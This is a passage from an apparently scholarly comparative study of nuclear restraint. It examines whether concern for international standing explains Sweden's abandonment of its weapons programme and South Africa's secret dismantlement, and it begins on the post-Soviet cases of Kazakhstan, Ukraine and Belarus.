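Sweden had its seat at the Geneva disarmament talks and its reputation as a serious voice on disarmament years before it gave up the option of building a bomb, which weakens the case that its leaders gave it up to be admired. Keeping the option open may even have helped Sweden's standing. Governments in the 1960s were worried about 15 to 20 countries that might build a bomb, including Sweden. Its proposals to limit the spread of nuclear weapons probably carried more weight because it could have built them itself.

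Erlander's private remarks don't suggest that admiration was a motive either. In 1956 he told his party's board that a decision to build nuclear weapons would hinder disarmament talks. In 1961 he told Undén that the weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. He made these arguments to colleagues rather than in speeches to the UN, and they were about safety. Jonter's list of causes includes public opposition, American policy, the tension between civilian and military aims, and Erlander's skill in handling the issue, but not prestige.

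Standing seems to have mattered more in making the decision acceptable at home. Brodén and colleagues describe disarmament diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans, because both sides of the Swedish debate could support it. A politician who had argued for ten years that Sweden needed the bomb could, without admitting defeat, back an ambitious foreign policy that its makers also presented as good for Swedish security. Disarmament diplomacy also had some of the same appeal as the weapons programme. The wish to use Sweden's unusual technical capacity had helped drive the programme, and politicians of all parties later took pride in Swedish technical expertise on disarmament.

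Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, gives identity a larger part. He argues that Swedish leaders, while running what was in effect a weapons programme, talked so much about disarmament and the virtues of neutrality that they helped to create an anti-nuclear public. When the time came to build the bomb, they feared the political consequences. The bomb had become incompatible with "Sweden's image of itself as the model peaceful state". On this view, a good-citizen identity that arose as a by-product of diplomacy became one cause of Sweden's decision to give up the bomb.

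The polls are consistent with this, since opinion turned while Undén and Myrdal were most active abroad. But Thorsson's federation, the churches, the labour unions and the action group were campaigning at home in the same years, and the polls can't separate their influence from the diplomats'. More than a third of Swedes already opposed the bomb in 1957, when the UN campaign had barely started.

There is better evidence that concern for its standing kept Sweden from restarting the programme. After 1968 the liberal, conservative and social democratic parties all supported disarmament diplomacy, and in June 1981, during a tense period of the Cold War, parliament voted unanimously to have the government look further into a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Nordic countries. A government that wanted to revive the weapons programme would have had to repudiate the policy for which Sweden was best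 known. Even so, Cole thought the end of the programme was "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban", because Sweden kept the ability to build a bomb.

### American fuel, a presumed guarantee and rival services

American influence is the strongest of the competing explanations. By 1960 the US government had a firm policy against a Swedish bomb and ways to apply pressure. Sweden was buying American missile systems and making them under licence, and its officers did not want to lose access to them. The United States also cut the price of enriched uranium at the end of the 1950s. This made light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium, much cheaper to run, but buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. Sweden decided that heavy-water reactors were too expensive for civilian use. Once it switched to light-water reactors, it no longer had a power programme that would produce plutonium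 for bombs almost automatically.

This explanation has the advantage of not depending on how Swedes saw themselves, but it still leaves a small role for Sweden's reputation. American officials feared that if such a peaceful and democratic country built a bomb, others would be much more likely to do the same, so Sweden's reputation made its restraint more valuable to them.

Historians have also asked whether Sweden gave up the bomb because it was already under American protection. A US National Security Council paper of 1960 said that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, but Jonter found no evidence that the Americans told the Swedish government of this intention. According to *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (OSW, 2026), an analysis by a Warsaw think tank, Stockholm secretly received assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear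 guarantees. Jonter's account is safer to follow because it rests on years of archival work, while OSW mentions the guarantees only in passing. The Swedish military seems to have believed in American protection anyway, and that belief made it easier for officers and Conservative politicians to accept giving up the bomb.

The officers also disagreed among themselves. The air force would have received most of the money for nuclear weapons, so the other services expected to lose out. Then the air force began to worry about paying for its new fighter. Cole argues that Sweden's overall budget could not support a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal all at once. He adds a strategic reason similar to Erlander's. The Soviet Union had warned that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that having the bomb would make their country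 a more likely target in a war between the blocs.

All these pressures were at work by the early 1960s, and they reinforced one another. American fuel was cheap, the officer corps was divided and two-thirds of the public were opposed, so Sweden would probably have stopped its weapons programme even if nobody abroad had admired it for doing so. Admiration alone seems less likely to have been enough if fuel had been expensive, the services united and the public in favour.

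### The ambition fades

Sweden's enthusiasm for disarmament began to fade in the 1990s. When Maj-Britt Theorin left her post as Sweden's disarmament representative in 1991, neither the incoming Conservative government nor the Social Democrats who followed in 1994 replaced her. Sweden joined NATO's Partnership for Peace in 1994 and the European Union, whose members included nuclear-armed France and Britain, in 1995, and its disarmament proposals became milder. It still helped to found the New Agenda Coalition, a group of countries calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons, in 1998. In 2003 the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, asked the former weapons inspector Hans Blix to set up an international commission on weapons of mass destruction.

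The centre-right governments of 2006 to 2014 dropped much of Sweden's disarmament diplomacy. Jonter and Rosengren point out that Sweden did not join Norway, Ireland, New Zealand and other like-minded countries in 2008 when they objected to letting India buy nuclear material without joining the NPT. In 2009 Sweden left a group it had helped to set up two years earlier, which was trying to get nuclear missiles taken off high alert. It withdrew from the New Agenda Coalition in 2013.

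The next foreign minister, the Social Democrat Margot Wallström, reversed course in 2014. She appointed a disarmament ambassador again, returned Sweden to the group on missile alert and joined the campaign to highlight the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. In 2017 Sweden helped negotiate the treaty banning them. The government then declined to sign it, after opponents argued that signing would endanger cooperation with NATO and an official inquiry concluded that it would endanger Swedish security.

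Changes of government and of diplomatic partners explain the rises and falls in Sweden's disarmament ambition better than a growing threat from Russia does. Changes of government had a similar effect on Australia's language of good citizenship. Sweden's ambition first declined after the Cold War, when the country felt safe enough to run down its armed forces, and revived in the year Russia annexed Crimea. As a neutral country in Geneva, Sweden could gain standing by criticising the nuclear powers, but as an EU member and NATO partner it worked with some of them and wanted their good opinion. Brodén and colleagues say that Sweden increasingly sidelined bolder proposals in favour of measures its European and transatlantic partners could accept. This is consistent with a state that cares what others think of it, and suggests that Sweden was now seeking the approval of a different group of states.

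### Under NATO's umbrella

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led a Social Democratic government to apply to join NATO, giving up Sweden's long-standing policy of staying out of alliances, which had survived the annexation of Crimea. The same party had earlier stopped Sweden's nuclear weapons programme. Sweden became a member in March 2024, which brought it under the protection of American nuclear weapons, and it now sits in the Nuclear Planning Group, which shapes NATO's nuclear policy.

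The government tried to keep part of the old policy. When Sweden joined NATO, the government declared that it had not agreed to the deployment of nuclear weapons in Sweden, and the parties then in opposition supported the declaration. But Sweden, unlike Finland, has no law against hosting such weapons. The 2024 defence agreement that gives American forces access to 17 Swedish bases does not exclude them either, although Norway's and Denmark's agreements do. The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said there should be no reason to store American nuclear weapons in Sweden in peacetime. In February 2026 the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said Sweden should permit nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime. Neither the United States nor France plans to station any there permanently.

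Swedish forces have meanwhile started to practise for nuclear operations. Gripen fighters first took part in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, in October 2025, in a conventional role escorting and protecting the aircraft on nuclear missions. Sweden announced in *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (Regeringskansliet, 2026) that Gripens and personnel would join the exercise from 13 October 2026. Forces News reported in *Unity and resolve* that the exercise took place in Italy and involved 17 nations.

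Sweden, which decided against building its own bomb, has also turned to France. Kristersson received President Emmanuel Macron on 31 August 2026 for a signing ceremony, which the government presented as a deepening of defence cooperation in *Sverige och Frankrike fördjupar försvarssamarbetet* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). From 16 to 18 November, Rafale fighters and a tanker from the French Strategic Air Forces, whose task is to deliver French nuclear weapons, flew with Gripens over northern Sweden. *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first exercise under Macron's "forward deterrence" initiative. No nuclear weapons were involved, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' press release, *Excalibur*.

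Sweden still has no nuclear weapons of its own, but some Swedes want to reopen that question too. In January 2026 an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* argued that northern Europe needed to discuss its own deterrent, because the United States had become unpredictable and politics in France and Britain might also take a bad turn. It said Sweden should lead the discussion and listed among the country's qualifications its experience of running a weapons programme in the 1960s. Politicians have not taken up the idea. When American protection looked less certain, the government talked to Paris and London about French and British protection.

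That response fits a country that doesn't see itself as a nuclear power, but it also fits one that has weighed the difficulties of building a bomb. Sweden has three nuclear power plants but does not enrich uranium, and to build a bomb it would have to break or leave the NPT. Going without one requires little sacrifice while an ally offers nuclear protection, so Sweden's restraint would be stronger evidence of an identity motive if no ally did.

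### What Swedes now think

Public opposition to a Swedish bomb is about as strong as it was in 1965. In a survey by the University of Gothenburg's SOM Institute in autumn 2025, 13 percent of 1,776 respondents said it was a good proposal for Sweden to acquire its own nuclear weapons and 67 percent said it was a bad one, with half of all respondents choosing "very bad". In *Har svenskarna slutat ängslas och lärt sig älska bomben?* ("Have Swedes stopped worrying and learned to love the bomb?"), Cassel, Rönnerstrand and colleagues (2026) found majorities against the proposal among supporters of every party in parliament. In a January 2026 Novus poll cited by OSW, 17 percent were in favour and 68 percent against.

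Support for a Swedish bomb was 12 percent among people who were very worried about Russia and 22 percent among those who were not worried at all, though only 50 people were in the second group. If Swedes opposed the bomb because they felt safe without it, support should have been higher among the worried. Political outlook and trust in other people predicted support better than fear of war did. Cassel and colleagues conclude that these attitudes reflect politics and ideology more than perceived threats. That is closer to identity than to a calculation about security, but respondents were not asked for their reasons, and all the factors together explained only 12 percent of the variation in answers.

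Opinion on hosting other countries' weapons appears less settled. In January 2024 Novus ran a poll for Svenska Läkare mot Kärnvapen, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The group reported in *En majoritet vill ha en policy som förbjuder kärnvapen i Sverige* (2024) that 66 percent wanted a policy ruling out nuclear weapons in Sweden, while 18 percent opposed such a policy and thought it should be possible to place the weapons there. Two years later, in the Novus poll that OSW cites, 55 percent still opposed deploying American nuclear weapons and 41 percent supported it. The questions differed, so the rise from 18 to 41 percent surely exaggerates the change.

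The Social Democrats have kept to a position between the two policies. Before the September 2026 election they told the doctors' group, for its party survey *Riksdagsenkät 2026* (2026), that Sweden should have a policy, as the other Nordic countries do, of not allowing nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. That policy would not rule out accepting nuclear weapons during a war.

The self-image that Sweden formed in the 1960s has lasted, but it now rules out much less. Most Swedes still don't want their country to build a bomb, but they have accepted an alliance that relies on other countries' bombs, and their diplomats no longer lead the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. The youngest adults are the least opposed to a Swedish bomb. Support was 21 percent among people aged 16 to 29 and 9 percent among those over 65, and it reached 36 percent among young men on the political right.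 A single survey can't show whether young people will change their minds as they grow older or whether opposition will decline as the generation that remembers Myrdal dies.

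## South Africa: secret dismantlement and the return from isolation

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had started a seventh before it destroyed them all. No other country has given up a nuclear arsenal it made itself. F. W. de Klerk, who gave the order, was the last president under apartheid, the system of racial segregation through which a white minority ruled the country. He later described the decision as part of South Africa's return to the international community. But he kept it secret for three years, which is hard to explain if he was seeking admiration.

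### Six bombs and a plan to force Western help

The programme grew out of civilian nuclear research in the 1960s. In 1974 the government decided to prepare an underground explosion in the Kalahari Desert, officially for peaceful purposes. Soviet satellites spotted the test site in 1977, Moscow alerted Washington, and South Africa shut the site down after the United States protested. The following year the government formally decided to build a secret nuclear deterrent.

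Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, use South African, American and British archives to trace the fears behind that decision. Portugal's colonial governments in Angola and Mozambique had collapsed, and from 1975 Soviet-backed Cuban troops built up in Angola, where South African forces were also fighting. In 1976 the US Congress ended covert American support for South Africa's part in that war. The South African government concluded that nobody would come to its aid.

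South Africa's nuclear strategy was mainly meant to secure Western help in a crisis. At first the government would leave others unsure whether it had the bomb. If a serious military threat arose, it would privately tell the United States and other Western governments about its weapons, hoping to frighten them into intervening. If they didn't, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one.

The threat then receded. On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement that led to the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola and to independence for Namibia, which South Africa had controlled since the First World War. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and within two weeks appointed an expert committee to review the nuclear deterrent. In November he told the agencies involved to end the programme, and on 26 February 1990 he ordered them to dismantle the weapons.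 They melted down the bomb casings and destroyed the blueprints. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

On 24 March 1993, De Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Most members and journalists had expected news about the negotiations for a new constitution, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2024).

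### "A respected member of the international community"

The case for a status motive usually starts with two of de Klerk's speeches. In the first, on 2 February 1990, he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, announced that he would release its leader, Nelson Mandela, and promised to normalise South Africa's foreign relations. The order to dismantle the weapons followed 24 days later. In the second, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, de Klerk (1993) said that by 1989 the deterrent had become superfluous and also "an obstacle to the development of South Africa's international relations". He added that world opinion had turned against nuclear weapons and that joining the NPT could bring significant advantages.

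The first speech is weak evidence, since the bombs were still secret and normal relations could mean trade as easily as respect. The second is weak because it came three years after the decision. But a private memo, which Van Wyk and Möser found in the foreign ministry's archives, supports them. Someone at the ministry, probably the minister, Pik Botha, or his most senior official, wrote it in September 1988, a year before de Klerk took office, to oppose further work on the weapons. Armscor, the state arms company, and the Atomic Energy Corporation still wanted to keep a military programme.

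In the memo, the ministry considered three justifications for the bomb: that South Africa would eventually use it, that it deterred enemies, and that it was a source of national pride. The ministry couldn't see a target for it in "the sparsely populated openness of Africa". Deterrence had not stopped ANC attacks or foreign sanctions, and revealing the bomb might provoke the superpowers into striking first. South Africans would hardly feel proud to learn that their country was desperate enough to need nuclear weapons. They would take more pride in its "becoming a respected member of the international community" and "a leader within the nuclear family".

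This is some of the best evidence of a status motive in any case of nuclear disarmament, because officials appealed to standing in private, before the decision, while arguing with colleagues who disagreed. Their view also reached de Klerk, who recalled Botha telling him that better relations with the world required releasing Mandela and giving up the bomb to join the NPT. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, remembered de Klerk telling the expert committee at its first meeting that the weapons would be "a liability in South Africa gaining international acceptance".

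The memo gave more space to danger and futility than to pride, though, and the ministry had its own reasons for writing it. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, had sidelined the diplomats in favour of the armed forces and the intelligence services, and diplomats would matter more in a country that needed foreign approval. This looks like Sagan's domestic politics model, with one department using the country's standing as an argument against others.

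The ministry wanted South Africa to be a respected nuclear country without weapons, rather than a moral example. That April, the CIA (1988) saw the same ambition. It expected Pretoria's doubts about how much it would gain from the NPT to matter less than its wish for recognition "as an advanced nuclear state" and its interests in nuclear trade and in staying in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

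There is less evidence that South Africa's leaders thought the bomb was wrong. De Klerk said in later interviews that dismantling it "was the right thing to do" and that destroying a neighbour's city would have been unspeakable. Yet as minister of mines he had sat on the cabinet committee that oversaw the programme from 1978. Das (2022), in *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa*, argues that outside moral pressure probably contributed to the disarmament, because anti-apartheid campaigners had made the bomb part of their case against the regime. Das accepts that de Klerk's moral explanation might be a later justification, and the government destroyed most of the records that could have settled the matter.

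### Threat, sanctions and fear of an ANC bomb

The simplest rival explanation is that South Africa no longer needed the weapons. Möser gives this explanation the most weight in his archival history, *Disarming Apartheid* (Möser, 2024). According to MacKinnon's (2025) review of the book, Möser argues that the end of the Cold War, and particularly the reduced threat from Soviet- and Cuban-aligned neighbours, enabled de Klerk to dismantle the arsenal and persuade the security establishment to accept the NPT. De Klerk told Möser that the changed situation had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments.

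Babbage (2004) objects in *White Elephants* that a smaller threat explains why South Africa could do without the bombs but not why it destroyed them. Officials put the programme's total cost at 750 million rand, less than half a percent of defence spending, although the ANC suspected the true figure was much higher. The bombs were secret, so they provoked nobody. No other nuclear power had scrapped its whole arsenal because a threat had passed.

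The end of the war in Angola explains South Africa's decision only in part. By de Klerk's own account, the weapons had become superfluous and were also an obstacle to the country's international relations. The end of the war helps explain why South Africa could give them up with little loss. The harm in keeping them depended on what other governments would do if South Africa stayed outside the NPT, or if they found the bombs.

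South Africa also had material incentives to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 Britain told Pretoria that European countries would probably lift their ban on nuclear cooperation if it signed, and the United States later lifted its nuclear sanctions. But most sanctions were a response to apartheid, and signing would not remove those. MacKinnon reports that Möser considers this perhaps the greatest difficulty with joining, because the remaining sanctions would have undercut the benefits of nuclear trade. The Atomic Energy Corporation had also concluded that its enriched uranium would be too expensive to sell abroad. *Disarmament dividend* (Möser, 2025) concludes that promises of sanctions relief will rarely persuade a country to disarm if it is also under sanctions for several other reasons.

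The modest material rewards probably made recognition matter more. Babbage doubts that too, arguing that South Africa was an outcast because of apartheid, so ending apartheid, as de Klerk was already doing, would have been enough to win acceptance. This seems to underestimate the danger of being caught. Washington already suspected that South Africa had some nuclear capability, and if the new South Africa had been found hiding six bombs, other governments would have had a fresh reason to shun it. Stumpf wondered whether the world would have accepted Mandela "with 'nukes in his backyard'". Möser likewise argues that secretly keeping the weapons would have undermined the new state's legitimacy and barred it from legally joining the NPT.

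Babbage's own explanation is that de Klerk wanted to stop a future ANC government from inheriting the bomb, and that destroying the weapons and joining the NPT would bind his successors. De Klerk did move quickly, and some officials did have this fear. Niel Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, said he had worried about the weapons reaching the ANC, partly because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. By November 1989 the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT soon because the ANC might come to power.

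Möser concedes that some in the security establishment may have feared an ANC bomb, but according to MacKinnon, Möser found no evidence in the archives or his interviews that this fear led to disarmament. Stumpf also denied that it had been de Klerk's reason. He remembered de Klerk worrying that the handover from a white minority to a black majority was complicated enough without nuclear weapons. These denials are some evidence, but a politician who had acted out of distrust of a black government would have had good reason not to say so afterwards. MacKinnon also criticises Möser's book for paying little attention to the ANC. Fear of an ANC bomb remains a plausible contributing motive, but nobody has traced it to de Klerk himself.

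### Destroyed out of sight

De Klerk's expert committee recommended in November 1989 that the government scrap the weapons and keep both their existence and their destruction secret. The government kept the secret even after it joined the NPT, which did not require members to disclose past programmes. Babbage thinks de Klerk would probably have stayed silent about the bombs if he had not come under suspicion.

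By early 1993 the ANC and American officials were alleging that South Africa might have hidden bomb components. *South Africa comes clean*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presents de Klerk's announcement as a response to these allegations. The CIA's *South Africa*, a briefing written the day after the speech, describes it as an attempt to end international and domestic scrutiny. De Klerk told parliament that the allegations were harming the country's commercial nuclear programme. He was mainly defending South Africa's reputation for keeping to the treaty.

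No foreign inspectors watched the dismantling. De Klerk appointed a single auditor, a South African professor of nuclear physics, to check in secret that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for. This secrecy is strong evidence against the idea that the bombs were destroyed to win admiration.

The secrecy counts much less against a desire to stop being a pariah. Foreign governments could not reward South Africa for destroying bombs they did not know about, but they could reward it for joining the NPT, and it could not honestly join until the bombs were gone. In September 1991, two months after joining, South Africa resumed its seat at the IAEA's General Conference without opposition, ending an absence of 12 years. De Klerk did not reveal that the weapons had existed until 18 months later. The foreign ministry had wanted membership and respect in 1988, and a clean record was more useful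 for that than a dramatic confession. An announcement in 1990 would also have shown that South African officials had misled other governments for years.

Van Wyk and Möser explain that de Klerk delayed joining the treaty partly because the white right wing might see it as a sell-out. Concern about his voters' pride also gave him good reason to keep quiet about scrapping the country's most powerful weapons. MacKinnon describes another reason for the delay, taken from Möser's book. The government wanted neighbouring states opposed to apartheid to join first, so that it could present accession as a political victory, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to press those states to sign.

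The secrecy is compatible with good-citizen identity, because a state can act on that identity without others knowing. But the same government had also built the bombs in secret, and its private papers contain far more about respect, danger and cost than about any belief that South Africa was not the kind of country to have nuclear weapons.

De Klerk claimed credit after he disclosed the programme. He called the voluntary dismantling an "unprecedented act", hoped it would inspire other countries, and expected that having built and abandoned a bomb would help South Africa in talks on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa. By 1993 he clearly saw that giving up the bomb could raise South Africa's standing. This doesn't show that he expected it to in 1990, when the plan was to keep the programme and its dismantling secret.

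### The government that inherited the credit

Mandela became president in May 1994, after the ANC won the country's first fully democratic election. The ANC had no bombs to give up, but it had long opposed them. Abdul Minty, its leading nuclear specialist, had campaigned against the apartheid government's programme for decades. But Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, a friend of the ANC, later regretted the loss of the home-grown African skills that had gone into the bomb.

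The new government made disarmament part of the national identity. In *South Africa's Nuclear Diplomacy Since the Termination of Its Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the political scientist Jo-Ansie van Wyk (2014), not the Anna-Mart van Wyk who wrote with Möser, describes how it built an identity as a good international citizen. In her account, democratic South Africa defined itself against its own past, whereas states usually define themselves against other states. The apartheid government had built the bomb in secret and smuggled nuclear equipment, so openness and support for the NPT became ways to show that the country had changed.

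This identity may help explain why no later government has reversed de Klerk's decision, but it can't explain the decision itself, because the people who held it were not in power when he made it. Jo-Ansie van Wyk notes that South Africa still has enough enriched uranium, technology and skill for a weapons programme, and attributes its restraint to the influence, prestige and trade it gained by giving one up. But the identity has not been seriously tested, because no South African government since 1994 has faced anything like the threat that apartheid's leaders saw in Angola.

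### A change of policy in sixteen days

South Africa first had a chance to use its new standing at the NPT conference of April and May 1995. The treaty had been in force for 25 years, and its members had to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States wanted an indefinite extension without conditions. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that South Africa had just joined, wanted a limited extension so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

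South Africa's diplomats privately agreed with the second group. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) uses newly declassified papers and interviews to show that the diplomats favoured a series of fixed periods, each needing a fresh vote to begin. They expected most countries to want five-year periods and the Americans to accept nothing under 25 years, and planned to propose 15 as a way to break the deadlock. Meanwhile, they told American officials that they supported a "perpetual" extension, and the Americans did not realise that the South Africans distinguished this from an indefinite one.

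Peter Goosen, who had directed non-proliferation policy at the foreign ministry, explained this vagueness in a memo in February 1995. If South Africa committed itself to nothing, it could "act as the broker between the NAM and the developed countries". He was pleased with the recognition South Africa's private proposal had already received, such as an invitation to a dinner where 12 countries discussed how to make the conference succeed. So the diplomats wanted a prominent role before they knew which outcome they would promote.

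On 1 April, 16 days before the conference opened, officials presented eight options at a meeting near Pretoria. Goosen recalled that the most senior politician there simply said that South Africa should support indefinite extension. According to the attendance list, this was Thabo Mbeki, Mandela's deputy. His decision overruled the diplomats and Minty, who apparently wanted an even shorter extension than they did. Mbeki also proposed a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation by which members could judge the treaty's progress, but South Africa's support for extension would not depend on them. Goosen and a colleague, neither of whom had ever attended an NPT review conference, had 24 hours to write a first draft of the principles.

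Nobody has established why Mbeki did this. No minutes of the meeting are available, and Onderco and Van Wyk could not get an interview with him. He had recently returned from Washington, where President Bill Clinton had told him that extending the treaty was his top foreign policy priority, and Vice President Al Gore had also written to him. Goosen remembered hearing a different argument at the meeting, that freedom from the threat of weapons of mass destruction was almost a human right. Mbeki repeated a version of it in a letter to Gore on 10 April, linking arms control to South Africa's commitment to democracy and human rights. The diplomats had not used this argument in their memos. Onderco and Van Wyk leave open whether it was Mbeki's reason or a dignified way to present a concession to Washington.

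*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) attributes the extension itself to American power. With the Soviet Union gone, non-aligned states could no longer play one superpower off against the other. American officials got the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats and could attend. Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and Mexico, and shortly before the conference his secretary of state mentioned that an American-led aid package had saved Mexico's economy. Craig and colleagues consider the result a decisive defeat for governments that wanted to make the extension conditional on disarmament.

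Onderco and Van Wyk reply that American pressure alone can't explain South Africa's choice, since the United States also lobbied 70 other countries. This argument is weak, because the lobbying could have worked on many of them. Their stronger evidence is that Mbeki's principles were South Africa's own idea, although Goosen drew on Canadian thinking when he drafted them. They also accept that the extension would probably have passed without South Africa. In early April, German diplomats counted 101 countries firmly in favour, and 90 votes would have been enough.

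The two accounts fit together fairly well. The United States had the votes for an indefinite extension, and South Africa helped make it acceptable to countries that disliked it. Its diplomats showed 15 drafts of the principles to other delegations, and on 12 May the conference adopted a version of them, a stronger review process and the extension, all without a vote. Onderco and Van Wyk argue that without a compromise like this, the extension would have followed a bitter fight and left the treaty weaker. Miguel Marín-Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who led the non-aligned supporters of disarmament, thought the conference had wasted a unique opportunity.

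The conference brought South Africa recognition. Gore met only the South African and Egyptian delegations during his visit to New York, and he told his own diplomats to work closely with the South Africans. Like Norway in its peace diplomacy, South Africa had become useful to a great power. It is hard to say how much of the welcome was for giving up the bomb and how much was for Mandela, the end of apartheid or siding with the United States.

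### What the new role brought

Jo-Ansie van Wyk describes South Africa's approach after 1990 as niche diplomacy, in which a middle power concentrates on a subject where it has unusual expertise. South Africa joined the four main groups that control exports of nuclear, missile and other military technology. It supported the Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone and came into force in 2009. It has chaired the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which oversees compliance with the treaty, and has hosted it since November 2010. Van Wyk concludes that these activities raised the country's influence, status and prestige.

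The memberships and offices were gains for a country that had been shut out of such bodies, but not all of them were rewards for disarmament. South Africa had the most advanced nuclear industry in Africa, and export-control groups need to include countries that can export nuclear goods. South Africa was also the only country that had built nuclear weapons and then given them up, which probably helped its diplomats speak to both nuclear and non-nuclear states. It is harder to show that other governments deferred to them as a result.

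South African citizens took part in the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose black market supplied nuclear technology to countries including Libya and North Korea. The government was not involved, and Minty, by then its representative at the IAEA, reported the matter to the agency. Still, Jo-Ansie van Wyk writes that such incidents undermined the government's efforts to present South Africa as a rehabilitated nuclear state. Under Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, South Africa's support for Iran's nuclear programme also worried the established nuclear powers.

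South Africa has also kept a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. De Klerk announced in 1993 that the material from the weapons would be used to make medical isotopes, and South Africa became one of the world's leading producers of them. MacKinnon notes that ANC governments have kept significant amounts of the uranium despite American efforts to get them to give it up. A government that cared only about Washington's approval would probably have agreed. Jo-Ansie van Wyk describes a country that strongly defends every state's right to peaceful nuclear technology, including its own. In that respect the ANC kept the foreign ministry's 1988 ambition to be a leading nuclear country without the bomb.

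## Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus: inherited weapons and the image of a new state

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Unlike South Africa, the other three had not decided to build their weapons, and none of them could fire one without Moscow. All three joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

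Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus were new countries that most foreigners knew little about, so they had a lot to gain from a good first impression. But they gave up much less than a working arsenal, so their choice is weaker evidence of how highly they valued international standing.

### Warheads without a trigger

*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) reconstructs all three cases from archives and interviews in the former Soviet republics and the United States. Kazakhstan had 104 intercontinental missiles with 1,040 warheads, and 40 bombers with 370 nuclear cruise missiles. On paper this was the world's fourth-largest arsenal. Launch authority lay with Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the marshal commanding the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics. The cables for launch orders led directly to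 Moscow. Kazakhstan could neither fire the missiles nor stop Moscow from firing them from Kazakh territory.

Seizing the weapons would not have helped Kazakhstan much. Most of the officers were Slavs, and the new state could not rely on their loyalty. The missiles were aimed at the United States, which President Nursultan Nazarbayev was courting. Kazakhstan also had no missile industry that could retarget or replace them.

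Kazakhstan controlled its nuclear material and most of its nuclear facilities. It had uranium mines, a large fuel plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk that held almost 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a reactor on the Caspian Sea whose spent fuel contained about three tonnes of plutonium. It lacked plants to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Still, fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to make, and Budjeryn calls the Kazakh and Ukrainian inheritances "a generous starter package for any aspiring proliferator".

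So Kazakhstan lost bargaining power rather than a deterrent when it gave up the warheads. Its handling of the nuclear material is better evidence that it did not want a bomb. In 1994 it let the United States fly the enriched uranium out in a secret operation, Project Sapphire. Under a 1995 agreement, the United States paid to seal the tunnels and boreholes at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Kazakhstan has also never sought its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. These steps closed off a real, though distant, option of building a bomb. They don't show that Kazakhstan acted for the sake of its standing, because officials also feared that another state or a terrorist group would obtain material they could not afford to protect.

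### The "temporary nuclear state"

*Atomic Steppe* (Kassenova 2022) gives the fullest account from the Kazakh side. Togzhan Kassenova is a nuclear policy scholar from Almaty whose father, Oumirserik Kassenov, headed the think tank that advised the government on its nuclear policy. She warns readers that this family connection and her attachment to the country could bias her.

Kazakhstan's government advisers considered keeping the weapons, sharing control of them with Russia or the CIS, and giving them up. The country had reason to feel threatened. Russian nationalists claimed its northern regions, where many ethnic Russians lived, and it had inherited the Soviet Union's border disputes with China. Kassenov nevertheless argued that having the weapons would make Kazakhstan more likely to be "turned into ashes" in a nuclear conflict. Tage Erlander had reached a similar conclusion about Sweden.

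Kazakhstan had economic reasons to give up its inherited nuclear weapons too. Its trade links had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, the state had almost no money, and it needed foreign companies to develop its oil. It also had no military or nuclear lobby of its own to argue for keeping the weapons.

Fear of becoming a pariah was another reason. Kassenova told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, in *Despite Russian Invasion Of Ukraine, Moscow's Neighbors Correct To Give Up The Bomb*, that Kazakhstan and Ukraine most needed to enter the international community "on good terms", and that forcing their way into the nuclear club would have made them outcasts. But she used "good terms" to mean foreign investment, technology and access to markets. A pariah state loses these benefits as well as respect, so fear of becoming one is not clear evidence that a state wants respect.

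Kazakhstan also took time to decide. In December 1991 Nazarbayev privately assured the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Kazakhstan would join the NPT. But at a press appearance with Baker that month, he said it would not give up all its nuclear weapons while Russia had any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kazakhs Won’t Give Up A-Arms Till Russia Does*. When the French foreign minister asked in January in what capacity Kazakhstan would join the treaty, Nazarbayev replied that it would "of course" join as a nuclear state. He was relying on the treaty's definition of a nuclear state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, since the first Soviet test took place in Kazakhstan in 1949.

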